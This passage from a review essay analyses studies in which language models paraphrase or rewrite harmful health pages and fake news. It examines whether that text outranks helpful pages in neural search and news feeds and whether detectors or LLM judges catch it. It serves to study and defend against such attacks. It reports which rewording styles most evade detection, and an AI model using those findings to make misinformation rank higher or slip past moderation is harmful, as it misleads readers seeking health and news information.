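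The researchers tried a second generator, a 14.8-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1, but only for the liar attack and for few-shot generation with unrelated examples. On TREC 2020, only 31.1% of its few-shot documents had a harmful stance, yet their MHDR was above 94.9% with every ranker.

That combination shows that a high MHDR can be misleading. More than two-thirds of these documents failed to take the harmful side, so they often did little or no harm when they outranked helpful pages. A method that wrote excellent, accurate answers could even have a perfect MHDR. The same problem could arise with a paraphraser that softened the claims it reworded, so it would be useful to report ranking results for only the paraphrases that remained harmful.

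### What the detection test can show

Bigdeli and colleagues do not state the paraphraser's detection pass rate in the text. This rate is the share of its documents that GPT-4o did not flag as adversarial. They group the paraphraser with the rewriter as attacks with weak ranking and "modest undetectability".

They do give figures for several other attacks, but even there the pass rate alone overstates success, because a document that isn't harmful should pass. The table's last column gives the possible range for the share of documents that were both harmful in stance and unflagged, calculated from the separate percentages for each.

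| Attack and generator | Collection | Harmful stance | Not flagged | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, unrelated examples, GPT-4o | TREC 2020 | 67.9% | 82.9% | 50.8% to 67.9% |
| Few-shot, unrelated examples, GPT-4o | TREC 2021 | 85.2% | 94.3% | 79.5% to 85.2% |
| Few-shot, same-question examples, GPT-4o | TREC 2021 | 98.7% | 85.6% | 84.3% to 85.6% |
| Few-shot, unrelated examples, DeepSeek | TREC 2020 | 31.1% | 97.9% | 29.0% to 31.1% |
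| Few-shot, unrelated examples, DeepSeek | TREC 2021 | 75.1% | 96.5% | 71.6% to 75.1% |

DeepSeek's documents for TREC 2020 have the highest pass rate in the table but the lowest share of successful attacks. On TREC 2021, the documents GPT-4o wrote from few-shot prompts passed more often when the examples were unrelated (94.3%) than when they were for the same question (85.6%), but this advantage could disappear once harmless documents are excluded.

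A more serious gap for studying paraphrasing is that Bigdeli and colleagues describe judging only the generated documents, although they included the human-written originals in the ranking comparison. Without a pass rate for the originals, the test cannot show whether paraphrasing made detection more or less likely. For example, GPT-4o might let 85% of the paraphrases pass. Paraphrasing would have made detection much less likely if GPT-4o passed 60% of the originals, but more likely if it passed 95% of them.

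The second case is quite possible, because the assessors had found the originals credible and many were probably written in the ordinary style of a news article or health website. GPT-4o may not have classified such pages as adversarial even before they were paraphrased. If most of the originals already passed, paraphrasing could not greatly increase the number that did.

The researchers don't describe running the test on the helpful pages either, so there is no false positive rate. If GPT-4o flagged 15% of the paraphrases and 15% of the helpful pages, its verdicts wouldn't help tell them apart. A 15% detection rate could be useful if it flagged none of the helpful pages.

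Another problem is that GPT-4o both wrote and judged the paraphrases. A model might pass text in its own style more readily, or it might recognise the style and flag it more often. The results for DeepSeek, the second generator, don't show which is true. GPT-4o passed DeepSeek's few-shot documents more often than its own, by 15 percentage points on TREC 2020 and about 2 on TREC 2021. This could mean GPT-4o judges its own writing more strictly, but DeepSeek's documents were also less likely to take the harmful side, so they contained less to flag.

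Using a different model as the judge would have removed the doubt. When Amirshahi and colleagues classified the stance of AI answers, they chose Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge because it came from a different family than the model that wrote the answers, and they checked its labels against a second model's. The paraphrasing study has no comparable check for stance or detection.

### How far the results reach

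The 422 paraphrases came from 296 harmful originals on 49 questions, so they are not 422 independent tests. Paraphrases of the same page are likely to rank in similar places. If a harmful page scored badly because it barely mentioned the query, its paraphrases probably would too.

The number of questions is a better guide to how much evidence there is. If the difference in MHDR between paraphrases and originals varied across questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average difference would have a margin of error of about 9 points with 22 questions and about 8 with 27. A 5-point drop after paraphrasing could then easily be due to chance. The real variation might be smaller or larger, but Bigdeli and colleagues report no significance tests that would help to judge it. Their claim that documents produced by few-shot generation outrank helpful pages far more often than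 paraphrases do is better supported, because that gap is more than 40 points in many cases.

The results from the four rankers are also not independent, because the rankers scored the same documents on the same questions and two of them are embedding models from one company. If GPT-4o paraphrased a few pages poorly, that would skew all four results. Agreement between the rankers would show that the result doesn't depend on one scoring method, but not that it holds for other questions.

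The results may not apply to every kind of paraphrasing, because Bigdeli and colleagues used only one prompt and one model to paraphrase, and they left the paraphraser out when they tried the second model. A paraphraser that stayed closer to the original might preserve more of its rank, while one that reworded the text heavily might lose more. Without a measure of how much the wording changed, readers can't tell whether a poor ranking reflects the attack in general or only this version of it.

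The attack is also meant to create variety, not only evade detection, but the study doesn't test whether it does. Although the researchers list an evaluation of stylistic diversity among their contributions, MHDR, stance alignment and the detection pass rate all treat each document separately. They don't show whether ten paraphrases of a page differ substantially or are almost identical.

An attacker could benefit from making several paraphrases even if the average one ranks below its original. Suppose a harmful page outranks 50% of the helpful pages, and three paraphrases of it outrank 20%, 40% and 75%. Their MHDR is 45%, lower than the original's 50%, but the best paraphrase ranks well above the original, and an attacker who publishes all three needs only one to succeed. Researchers could use the released data to check how often this happened by comparing each original with its highest-ranked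 paraphrase. They would need to allow for the number of paraphrases, because the best of several will tend to outrank the original even if rewording only shifts scores at random.

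## How rankers treat machine-reworded text in general

Paraphrasing harmful health pages often failed to raise their rank and in many cases lowered it. Results for ordinary text are mostly the opposite. Many neural rankers show source bias, meaning they rank a machine rewording of a human-written passage above the original.

*LLMs may Dominate Information Access* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to report that rankers favor machine-reworded text over human text. It found this bias in rankers that compare embeddings, and found it to be more severe in rankers that re-sort a first set of results. Older search formulas that match words vary in whether they prefer human or machine text, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

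### Two versions of every passage

The standard test of source bias uses a parallel corpus. Researchers have a language model reword each passage in a human-written collection, then pool the originals with the reworded versions, so each passage competes with one that means nearly the same thing. If a ranker responded only to meaning, neither version would consistently rank higher.

*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) used two parallel corpora that Dai and colleagues had made by rewording passages with Llama 2, a Meta language model. SciFact has 5,183 scientific passages and 300 test queries, each a claim to check. NQ320K has 109,739 passages and 7,830 test questions. The rewordings average 193 words against 202 for the originals in SciFact, and 174 against 200 in NQ320K.

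The researchers measure the ranking with NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, which gives more credit for relevant results near the top. For the first k results,

DCG@k = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

where relᵢ is 1 if the result in position i is relevant and 0 if it isn't. A relevant passage earns 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. NDCG@k is this sum divided by the highest sum that any ordering could reach, so a perfect ranking scores 1, or 100 on the scale that Xion and Nejdl use.

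They calculate NDCG twice for the same ranked list. The first calculation counts only relevant human passages as relevant, and the second counts only relevant machine passages. They then combine the two values into Relative Δ, which is the difference divided by the mean:

Relative Δ = (NDCG_human − NDCG_machine) / ((NDCG_human + NDCG_machine) / 2) × 100%

A negative value means machine text ranked higher. The scale runs from −200, if only machine passages score, to +200, if only human passages do.

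ANCE, an embedding ranker from 2020, had an NDCG@1 of 15.3 for human text and 24.7 for machine text on SciFact. Relative Δ is the difference, −9.4, as a percentage of the mean, 20, which gives −47.0. Xion and Nejdl print the formula without halving the sum in the denominator, which would give −23.5, but the values in their tables match only the halved version. For example, they report −117.2 for another ranker, and the printed formula cannot produce a value below −100.

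NDCG@1 is the share of queries with a relevant passage in first place. Out of 300 queries, ANCE put a relevant machine passage first about 74 times and a relevant human passage first about 46 times. On the other 60% of queries, it put an irrelevant passage first.

The size of Relative Δ depends heavily on how many results it covers (k). If a rewording ranks first and its human-written original second, Relative Δ for that query is −200 at k = 1, where the original scores 0, but about −45 at k = 5, where it scores 0.63. ANCE's value on SciFact likewise shrinks from −47.0 at k = 1 to −14.2 at k = 5. The two versions often both rank well, with the rewording slightly ahead.

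### Predictable wording as an explanation

LLM rewordings tend to have lower perplexity than their originals, so a ranker that scored predictable text higher would favour them. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this preference causes source bias.

In one experiment, Llama 2 reworded passages with different amounts of randomness in its word choice. Less randomness produced text with lower perplexity, and ANCE gave that text higher relevance scores. On each of three collections, the correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

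Correlations between averages can look far stronger than those between individual documents. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found correlations between perplexity and ranking scores of −0.021 to −0.033 for five rankers, across about 57.6 million query-document pairs. A correlation of −0.033 accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Wang and colleagues, who compared versions of the same passages, whereas most of the variation among the 57.6 million pairs comes from what the documents are about. Still, perplexity has little influence on a typical ranking and can decide the order only when two scores are already close.

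Wang and colleagues used two-stage regression to separate the effect of perplexity from that of meaning. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity only from whether a human or a machine wrote it. The second stage measures how the ranker's score changes with that predicted perplexity. They tested six rankers on three collections, and lower perplexity went with significantly higher scores in 10 of the 18 combinations. In two others, higher perplexity went with higher scores, but neither result was significant.

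This method assumes that the author of a passage, human or machine, affects its score only through perplexity. With two kinds of author, the estimate is the gap in scores divided by the gap in perplexity. If rewording raised the average score by 2 points and lowered perplexity by 10, the estimate would be −0.2 even if the real cause were shorter passages or a more formal tone. The regression shows that reworded text scored higher in many cases, but it can't identify perplexity as the reason.

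Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. Developers usually build a neural ranker from a language model that has learned to fill in missing words, and then train it further to match queries with documents. Let L₁ be the model's error in predicting a document's words, which corresponds to perplexity, and let L₂ be the negative of its relevance score. Under certain assumptions, the gradients of the two, which show how each would change with a small change to the document's embedding d, satisfy

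∂L₂/∂d = K ⊙ ∂L₁/∂d

where every entry of K is positive and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A small change to the embedding that makes the words easier to predict therefore also raises the relevance score.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The embeddings of a query and a relevant document must point in exactly the same direction, the part of the model that turns embeddings back into words must have a special mathematical form, and training for search must not break the link between the embeddings and that part. The proof covers only rankers that average the embeddings of a document's tokens. The theory predicts that rankers with a better grasp of language will search more accurately and show more source bias. Wang and colleagues found the expected link between language modelling and accuracy in five of their six rankers, but not in Contriever.

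Xion and Nejdl tested the explanation more directly by measuring perplexity from each ranker's own internal representation of the text, since the same passage can have different perplexity under different models. For each human passage and its rewording, they checked whether the version with lower perplexity also got the higher relevance score. Chance would give 50% agreement, and most results were near or below that. For Contriever on SciFact, agreement was 42.2% before training on search data and 46.1% afterwards.

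These perplexities were computed by attaching the word-predicting part of an older model, BERT, to each trained ranker. A poor fit between the two would add noise and pull agreement towards 50%, so the test may understate the role of perplexity. But it doesn't support the idea that a ranker gives a higher score to whichever version is more predictable to it.

### What training teaches a ranker

If source bias came from the underlying language model, a ranker should show it before any training on search data. Xion and Nejdl compared the same rankers before and after training on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. For Contriever, whose developers first train it on text without relevance labels, Relative Δ on SciFact fell from +19.9 to −25.5. Before the MS MARCO training, it ranked about 83 human and 68 machine passages first. Afterward,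 it ranked about 72 human and 93 machine passages first.

| Ranker | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| AugTriever Hybrid TQGen+ | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever Hybrid All | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

The values cover only the first result. Before training on MS MARCO, the rankers had no common preference. E5 strongly favoured machine text on one collection and human text on the other. After training, seven of the eight values were negative.

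Xion and Nejdl overstate the result when they say that this training consistently shifts rankings towards machine text, since three of the eight values moved towards human text, including both AugTriever values on NQ320K. The training seems to have replaced large, erratic preferences with a more regular preference for machine text. Some of the figures also rest on very few queries. For the AugTriever model that scored −75.9, a relevant human text ranked first on only about 9 of 300 queries, and a relevant machine text on about 20.

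The kind of text used in training can matter a great deal. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on human passages from NQ320K, its Relative Δ on that collection was +96.4, but when they trained it on Llama 2 rewordings of the same collection, the figure was −49.7. The questions were the same, so the difference must come from the wording of the passages.

Huang and colleagues tested the role of training on a larger scale, with 13 rankers and 14 datasets. They used a different measure, the share of the top five positions held by human text minus the share held by machine text, with higher positions given more weight. It runs from −1 to 1 and does not take relevance into account. A value of −0.1 means machine text held 55% of the weighted positions and human text 45%.

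Five of the rankers had learned mainly from relevance labels such as those in MS MARCO. All 70 of their results favoured machine text, with averages between −0.099 and −0.115. Five general-purpose embedding models gave mixed results. One favoured human text by 0.642 on one dataset, while another favoured machine text on 13 of the 14. Three rankers without relevance training also gave mixed results, but all three shifted towards machine text after training on MS MARCO.

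Huang and colleagues trace this to rankers' training examples, which teach a ranker to score relevant passages (positives) above other passages (negatives). People tend to mark clear, well-edited passages as relevant, while the negatives come from a more varied pool. In MS MARCO, the positives had lower perplexity than the rest of the collection and used slightly rarer, more specific words. LLM rewordings differed from human originals in the same two ways. A ranker can therefore learn to treat polish as a sign of relevance and later apply this to machine text.

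They tested the explanation by changing only the negatives. When the negatives were passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries, both sides of each comparison were equally polished, and the resulting ranker averaged −0.023. The average was −0.109 with negatives from the general collection and −0.097 with a mixture of the two.

Negatives from the general collection were also harder to tell apart from positives, because a search had chosen them for their similarity to the query. To test whether this difficulty was the cause, Huang and colleagues searched for difficult negatives among the passages relevant to other queries. The average was again −0.023, so the contrast in style seems to matter more than the difficulty. This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the bias changed with it. It also suggests a way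 to retrain rankers with less bias.

One of Xion and Nejdl's results doesn't fit the explanation well. Training on human passages from NQ320K, which is based on a set of real questions called Natural Questions, made all four of their rankers favour human text on that dataset. Yet another ranker, which Huang and colleagues tested and which was trained only on Natural Questions, favoured machine text on all 14 datasets, with an average of −0.263. The two teams' rankers may have learned from different kinds of negatives, or Xion and Nejdl's may have just become better at matching queries with the style of text they had trained on.

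Valentini (2026) found in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* that rankers trained on labelled data learn to favour certain document features regardless of relevance. Xion and Nejdl also cite Cao (2025), who found in *Writing Style Matters* that dense retrievers, which rank by comparing embeddings, favour particular styles, such as formal writing. If so, a paraphraser that made a casual page more formal could raise its rank even without making it more predictable.

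### Reworded fake news in a simulated news feed

None of these parallel corpora consists of falsehoods written to mislead. Hu and colleagues studied fake news, but in a system that recommends articles to readers instead of answering queries. Their data came from GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news that fact-checkers labelled real or fake, with records of who shared each item on Twitter. They took 5,000 users and treated their posts, reposts and comments as signs of interest.

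Hu and colleagues tested two news recommendation models, LSTUR and NRMS. In each test, a model received up to ten items from a user's history and ranked 20 candidates, half real news and half fake. They first used only human-written items and measured the relative advantage of real news, which is the real share of the top five minus the fake share, divided by the fake share. Real news made up 56.6% of the top five with LSTUR and 56.0% with NRMS, giving it advantages of 30.6% and 27.4%.

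Two language models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, then produced about 56,000 further items, half from each model. The machine versions of real news were all paraphrases, while those of fake news included paraphrases, more convincing rewrites and newly composed items. Only the paraphrases correspond to a paraphraser attack.

The first experiment added the machine versions to the candidate lists, which grew from 20 items to 40. Each list then had ten items of each of four kinds, so a random ordering would give each kind 25% of the top five places. The table shows each kind's share when the fake items were plain paraphrases.

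| Paraphraser and recommender | Fake, human | Fake, paraphrased | Real, human | Real, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, LSTUR | 23.1% | 23.8% | 25.6% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1, NRMS | 23.9% | 23.9% | 25.4% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, LSTUR | 22.2% | 24.0% | 23.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, NRMS | 23.4% | 23.5% | 23.9% | 29.3% |

Paraphrasing raised the ranking of fake news only slightly. The paraphrases' share was 1.8 percentage points higher than the originals' in one case, 0.7 in another and less than 0.1 in the other two. Real news gained more, between 1.4 and 6.8 points. Machine-written news as a whole did rank above human-written news, as Hu and colleagues say, but most of that lead came from paraphrases of true stories.

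Even so, the relative advantage of real news fell when the machine versions entered the lists. Hu and colleagues call this decline "truth decay".

| Generator and recommender | Human-written only | With paraphrased fake news | With more convincing rewrites | With newly composed fake news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, LSTUR | 30.6% | 13.5% | −0.8% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1, NRMS | 27.4% | 9.4% | −0.6% | 8.9% |
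| GPT-4o mini, LSTUR | 30.6% | 16.9% | 10.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, NRMS | 27.4% | 13.6% | 3.9% | 26.3% |

The change in list length may explain part of the fall, because doubling the list from 20 to 40 items reduces the top five places from a quarter of the list to an eighth. With human-written items alone, real news had a larger advantage in the top ten (37.5% with LSTUR) than in the top five (30.6%), so the advantage would probably be smaller still in a smaller fraction of the list. Adding an exact copy of every item might therefore produce some "truth decay" without any rewording, and a list with those copies would be a better baseline than the original 20 items.

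Comparisons between the three kinds of fake news avoid this problem because the lists are equally long. The convincing rewrites did the most damage, taking between 25.8% and 27.0% of the top five places. With Llama 3.1, they eliminated the advantage of real news. Newly composed items did no better than paraphrases, and those from GPT-4o mini ranked below the human-written fakes.

That order is a problem for the perplexity explanation, which Hu and colleagues adopt. They found that the perplexity of fake news fell with each level of machine involvement, so the newly composed items should have ranked highest, but in this experiment they didn't.

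In the second experiment, machine versions also replaced some or all of the items in the users' histories, as if people had already read and shared them. With paraphrased fake news, the advantage of real news stayed below its original level but hardly changed as the machine share of the histories grew. With the other kinds of fake news, more machine text in the histories reduced the advantage further when Llama 3.1 was the generator, but with GPT-4o mini the advantage stayed level or rose slightly.

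The third experiment added machine versions to the recommendation models' training data. With paraphrases, real news again had a smaller advantage than at the start, but the advantage stayed stable whatever share of the training data they made up. The convincing rewrites sometimes reversed it, and with enough newly composed items, fake news took more of the top five places than real news. Hu and colleagues present the results of the last two experiments mainly as charts. In both, plain paraphrasing had the mildest or most stable effect, and the large reversals came from methods that gave the language model more freedom.

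A news feed ranks items differently from a search engine. The recommendation models in the experiment rank items by their similarity to a user's past interests, not by how well they answer a question. The simulation also leaves out moderation.

### Why paraphrased health pages may have lost rank

The results for harmful health pages conflict with source bias less than they first appear to, because the two kinds of experiment compare reworded text with different things. Experiments on a parallel corpus compare a rewording with its own original, while the Mean Help-Defeat Rate (MHDR), which Bigdeli and colleagues used, compares it with helpful pages that have different content.

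A small preference for machine text can rank a paraphrase above its original without changing how many helpful pages it outranks. Suppose three helpful pages score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, a harmful page scores 0.75, and its paraphrase scores 0.76. Both versions outrank one of the three helpful pages, so the MHDR stays at 33%. If this happened with every page, source bias would look overwhelming even though the MHDR hadn't changed.

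This explains why paraphrasing might not help, but not why paraphrases often did worse than the originals. Either something lowered their scores, or the set of paraphrases over-represented weaker originals. The medical subject is an unlikely reason, because all five rankers trained on relevance labels favoured machine text on TREC-COVID and NFCorpus, two biomedical datasets that Huang and colleagues used.

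#### The choice of ranker

The two OpenAI embedding models in the health experiments are more like the general-purpose models in Huang and colleagues' tests, some of which favoured human text. Paraphrasing may well therefore lower scores with these two.

MonoBERT and MonoT5 are harder to explain. Both learned to rank from relevance data and both re-sort a set of results, and Dai and colleagues found source bias to be more severe in rankers that re-sort. The choice of ranker could account for the conflict only if the paraphrases lost rank mainly with the two embedding models. The published summary of the health results doesn't separate the rankers, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

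#### Length and the number of chunks

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* that embedding rankers often favour shorter documents, even over ones that contain the answer. The machine rewordings in most parallel corpora are shorter than the originals, so source bias could partly be a preference for shorter text.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of length by having another model write longer rewordings, which averaged between 3% and 45% longer than the human passages, depending on the dataset. For the five rankers with relevance training, the average preference for machine text shrank from about −0.105 to −0.047. Length therefore seems to matter a good deal, although the change of language model could also have affected the result. With the longer rewordings, most of the general-purpose models favoured human text on most datasets.

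In the health experiments, by contrast, a shorter page had fewer chunks and so fewer chances of a high score. A page of 2,048 tokens had seven overlapping chunks, and one of 1,024 tokens had three. If chunk scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of seven would average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean and the best of three 0.85, so halving a page would lower its best score by half a standard deviation on average.

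But a small cut of 15% would leave six chunks and reduce the expected best score by less than 0.1 standard deviations. The real effect would be smaller still because neighbouring chunks overlap. Length could explain a large drop only if GPT-4o condensed the pages severely, and a good summary might raise the score by bringing the relevant statements together in one chunk. This too is conjecture without the lengths of the health pages.

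The passages in the parallel corpora average between about 50 and 230 words, so most fit into a single chunk. Those experiments therefore would not show any effect of the number of chunks.

#### Lost query words

Fayyaz and colleagues also found that rankers give higher scores to documents that literally match the query's wording. If GPT-4o changed "put ice on a burn" to "apply something cold to the injured skin", the paraphrase would probably score lower, even with a ranker that captures the similarity in meaning.

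The rewordings in parallel corpora must lose some query words too, yet rankers trained on relevance labels usually rank them higher. Lost words can explain the conflicting results only if the paraphrased health pages lost more of them, or lost more important ones. That is possible because a medical query often depends on two terms, the treatment and the condition, and both have everyday and technical names. This explanation remains a guess until someone counts these terms in the originals and the paraphrases.

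#### Softened claims

GPT-4o may have weakened some false claims when paraphrasing them, for example by changing "cures" to "may help with". A ranker could give a lower score to a page that answers the question less directly, even though it doesn't check whether the answer is true. The high rank of newly written harmful documents, which can state their answer plainly, is consistent with this.

Hu and colleagues' results hint slightly in the same direction. When the same language models paraphrased news for the same feed, true stories rose noticeably in rank and false ones hardly rose at all. If the models hedged the false stories more, the paraphrases might have become less similar to what users had shared before. But the true and false stories may also have differed in subject or style before paraphrasing, and people checked only whether the paraphrases described the same event, not how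 firmly. No result here isolates softening, so its effect on rank is also conjecture.

#### Originals that were already polished

Rewording may raise a page's rank mainly by tidying rough prose. Among Huang and colleagues' datasets, those where machine rewording lowered perplexity the most tended to show more source bias.

| Dataset | Perplexity, human | Perplexity, reworded | Preference of the five rankers with relevance training |
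|---|---|---|---|
| Touché-2020 (arguments) | 32.8 | 22.5 | −0.168 to −0.247 |
| FiQA-2018 (finance questions) | 31.1 | 17.8 | −0.161 to −0.219 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 7.8 | 6.7 | −0.025 to −0.058 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 10.6 | 9.6 | −0.014 to −0.020 |
| TREC-COVID (biomedical research) | 10.6 | 9.4 | −0.134 to −0.340 |

TREC-COVID is a clear exception, so this is at most a tendency. It matters for the health experiments because assessors had found the harmful pages in them credible. Many of those pages were probably well written already, so GPT-4o would have had little to improve but could still have removed useful words. Paraphrasing crude spam might raise its rank more. The table gives some evidence of the tendency in ordinary text, but applying it to harmful pages is conjecture.

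The choice of paraphraser could also matter. Wang and colleagues compared rewordings of SciFact by four language models. Averaged over six rankers, Relative Δ for the first three results was −13.6 with Llama 2 but only −4.4 with GPT-4, and one ranker favoured the human originals over GPT-4's versions. Much of the evidence for source bias comes from Llama 2 rewordings, whereas GPT-4o paraphrased the health pages. However, newer OpenAI models don't always produce a weaker effect. In Hu and colleagues' feed, GPT-4o mini's paraphrases of real news rose further in the ranking than Llama 3.1's.

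Researchers could test most of these explanations with the data that Bigdeli and colleagues released. They could compare the scores of paraphrases and originals, first for whole pages and then for single chunks of equal length. If the paraphrases scored higher on single chunks but lower on whole pages, length would be the likely cause. If they scored lower on both, the next step would be to restore the missing query words and score the pages again.

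## Tests of detectors on paraphrased text

A paraphrase that ranks poorly in search can still do harm on social media, where it mainly has to get past moderation. To find out whether paraphrasing helps text get past moderation, researchers need to run the same detector on the originals, check that the paraphrases still make the same claims, and keep the false-alarm rate constant. Bigdeli and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge in their test but gave no results for the originals. Other studies include these results, but few meet all three conditions.

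### Fake-news detectors

Das and Dodge had three language models (Pegasus, GPT and Llama) paraphrase both the real and the fake items in their two collections. The COVID-19 collection has 5,524 real items and 5,030 fake ones. The other has about 12,800 statements by politicians, with six labels from "true" to "pants-fire". They tested 17 detectors: three language models, two older kinds of neural network, and 12 combinations of four standard classifiers with three ways of turning text into numbers. The table gives the average accuracy of all 17.

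| Version of the text | COVID-19 items | Politicians' statements |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written original | 89.4% | 23.7% |
| GPT paraphrase | 87.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama paraphrase | 86.3% | 24.2% |
| Pegasus paraphrase | 84.2% | 22.5% |

Every paraphraser lowered every detector's accuracy on the COVID-19 items, by 0.8 to 6.8 percentage points. With Pegasus, the average number of mistakes per 100 items rose from about 11 to 16. The detectors still classified most paraphrases correctly.

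The results on politicians' statements show very little about the effect of paraphrasing. Labelling every statement "half true" would be right 20.7% of the time, and the detectors did barely better than that on the originals, so paraphrasing could not lower their accuracy much.

| Detector, on COVID-19 items | Original | GPT | Llama | Pegasus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.0% | 92.2% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
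| T5 | 93.0% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama | 93.9% | 91.8% | 92.7% | 87.9% |
| CNN (neural network) | 92.0% | 90.3% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| LSTM (neural network) | 92.4% | 90.6% | 89.5% | 86.8% |
| Logistic regression on word embeddings | 86.8% | 86.0% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Decision tree on word counts | 85.6% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 80.4% |

Detectors built on language models remained the most accurate on paraphrased text, and Das and Dodge conclude that they hold up best. But logistic regression on word embeddings lost the least accuracy on average. Synonyms have similar embeddings, which may explain why replacing words affected it less than it affected a decision tree that counts exact words.

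These figures don't show how many more fake items got through. Accuracy counts both missed fakes and false alarms, and Das and Dodge also paraphrased the real items, which an attacker would have no reason to do. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 93% of fake items and 93% of real ones, and paraphrasing both lowers its overall accuracy to 88%. It might still catch 93% of the fakes but recognize only 83% of the real items, in which case the attacker would have gained nothing.

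Das and Dodge also don't say whether they trained the detectors only on the original text or retrained them on the paraphrases. If they didn't retrain them, the drop shows the effect of unfamiliar wording. If they did, it shows that the paraphrases are harder to classify even for a detector trained on similar ones.

Pegasus lowered detector accuracy the most, but its paraphrases of the COVID-19 items were also the least faithful to the original meaning, with BERTScore ratings about 1.8 standard deviations below GPT's. In some of its apparent successes, the paraphrase may have changed the claim, so that the original label no longer applied.

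#### Sentiment as an explanation

Das and Dodge suggest that paraphrasing misleads detectors by changing a text's sentiment. In one example, BERT correctly classified an item as fake but classified Llama's paraphrase of it as real. They used LIME to estimate how much each word contributed to the classification, and words such as "hoax" and "misinformation" had contributed heavily in the original. The paraphrase contained the phrase "essential tip" instead. A sentiment tool rated the original 0.58 negative and 0.01 positive, and the paraphrase 0.08 negative and 0.21 positive.

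Das and Dodge picked this example because BERT's verdict had changed, so it can't show how often a shift in sentiment causes such changes. In about 7% of GPT's paraphrases of the COVID-19 items, the balance between positive and negative sentiment shifted by more than 0.5. Those items could account for all of GPT's average effect of 2 points on accuracy, but Das and Dodge don't report whether the detectors' new mistakes were on them. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) describes the effect of LLM-generated changes in sentiment on fake-news detectors as unexplored.

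### Changes in wording and changes in tone

Early work suggests that changing the tone of false news makes it harder for people to recognise than changing its wording does. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, asked ten people to judge whether news items were factual just by reading them. On average, the readers recognised 40.7% of human-written false items, 38.4% of ChatGPT's paraphrases and 24.2% of its more convincing rewrites.

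Four of the ten readers did better on the paraphrases than on the originals, so that small difference could be due to chance. Nine did worse on the convincing rewrites. Every item in the experiment was false, so it could not measure false alarms, and a reader who distrusted everything would have scored 100%. Chen and Shu also report that LLM-generated misinformation can be harder for automatic detectors to catch than human-written misinformation with the same meaning.

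In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Lucas, Uchendu and colleagues (2023) also tested detectors on paraphrased news, but they had GPT-3.5 paraphrase true stories to make the "real" class and alter the stories' facts to make the "fake" class. Detectors they trained on this kind of data had an average F1 score, which penalizes both missed fakes and false alarms, of 0.97 to 0.98 on machine-written articles and only 0.70 on human-written ones.

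The two classes came from different instructions to GPT-3.5, and the detectors may have learned to recognise how those instructions affected style. Their high scores therefore don't mean that machine rewording makes falsehoods easy to catch. On machine-written articles based on later news, the detectors' scores fell to between 0.71 and 0.76.

#### Language models as judges

In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) tested language models that judge articles without special training. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and three collections of real and fake news. GPT-3.5 had rewritten the articles in four tones.

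Objective and neutral rewrites reduced the judges' accuracy only a little, and on one collection it rose slightly. Sensational and emotional rewrites reduced it to between 58% and 83% of its original level. The objective and neutral rewrites are closest to a plain paraphrase, so the result seems to favour the defender.

But GPT-3.5 had rewritten the real articles too, and accuracy can stay the same even when rewriting helps an attacker. Suppose a judge is right about 70% of fake articles and 70% of real ones. If a neutral tone makes every article look more credible, the judge might then be right about 50% of the fakes and 90% of the real articles. Accuracy would still be 70%, but the share of fakes that pass would have risen from 30% to 50%.

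Singh and colleagues also used fake articles that imitated CNN or the New York Times and real ones that imitated one of two tabloids, the National Enquirer or The Sun. Averaged over the four pairings, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level. With the most damaging pairing, every judge did worse than chance on every collection.

Testing detectors on paraphrased real articles as well as fake ones overstates what a paraphraser attack could achieve. On one collection, Llama's accuracy fell from 87% to 37%. If Llama had been equally accurate on real and fake articles before paraphrasing, missing every fake would have lowered its accuracy only to about 43%, so errors on the paraphrased real articles would account for part of the fall. Singh and colleagues leave separate results for real and fake articles to future work. They also assume that the rewrites kept the original facts.

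The judges' confidence stayed high when they were wrong. On the same collection, the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy grew from 1.6 percentage points to about 34. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to human moderators would therefore miss many of these mistakes.

Fake-news detectors also depend on tone. In a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, cited by Singh and colleagues, rewriting fake articles in the neutral, authoritative style of a credible outlet lowered detectors' F1 scores by up to about 38%.

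### Several attempts at the same text

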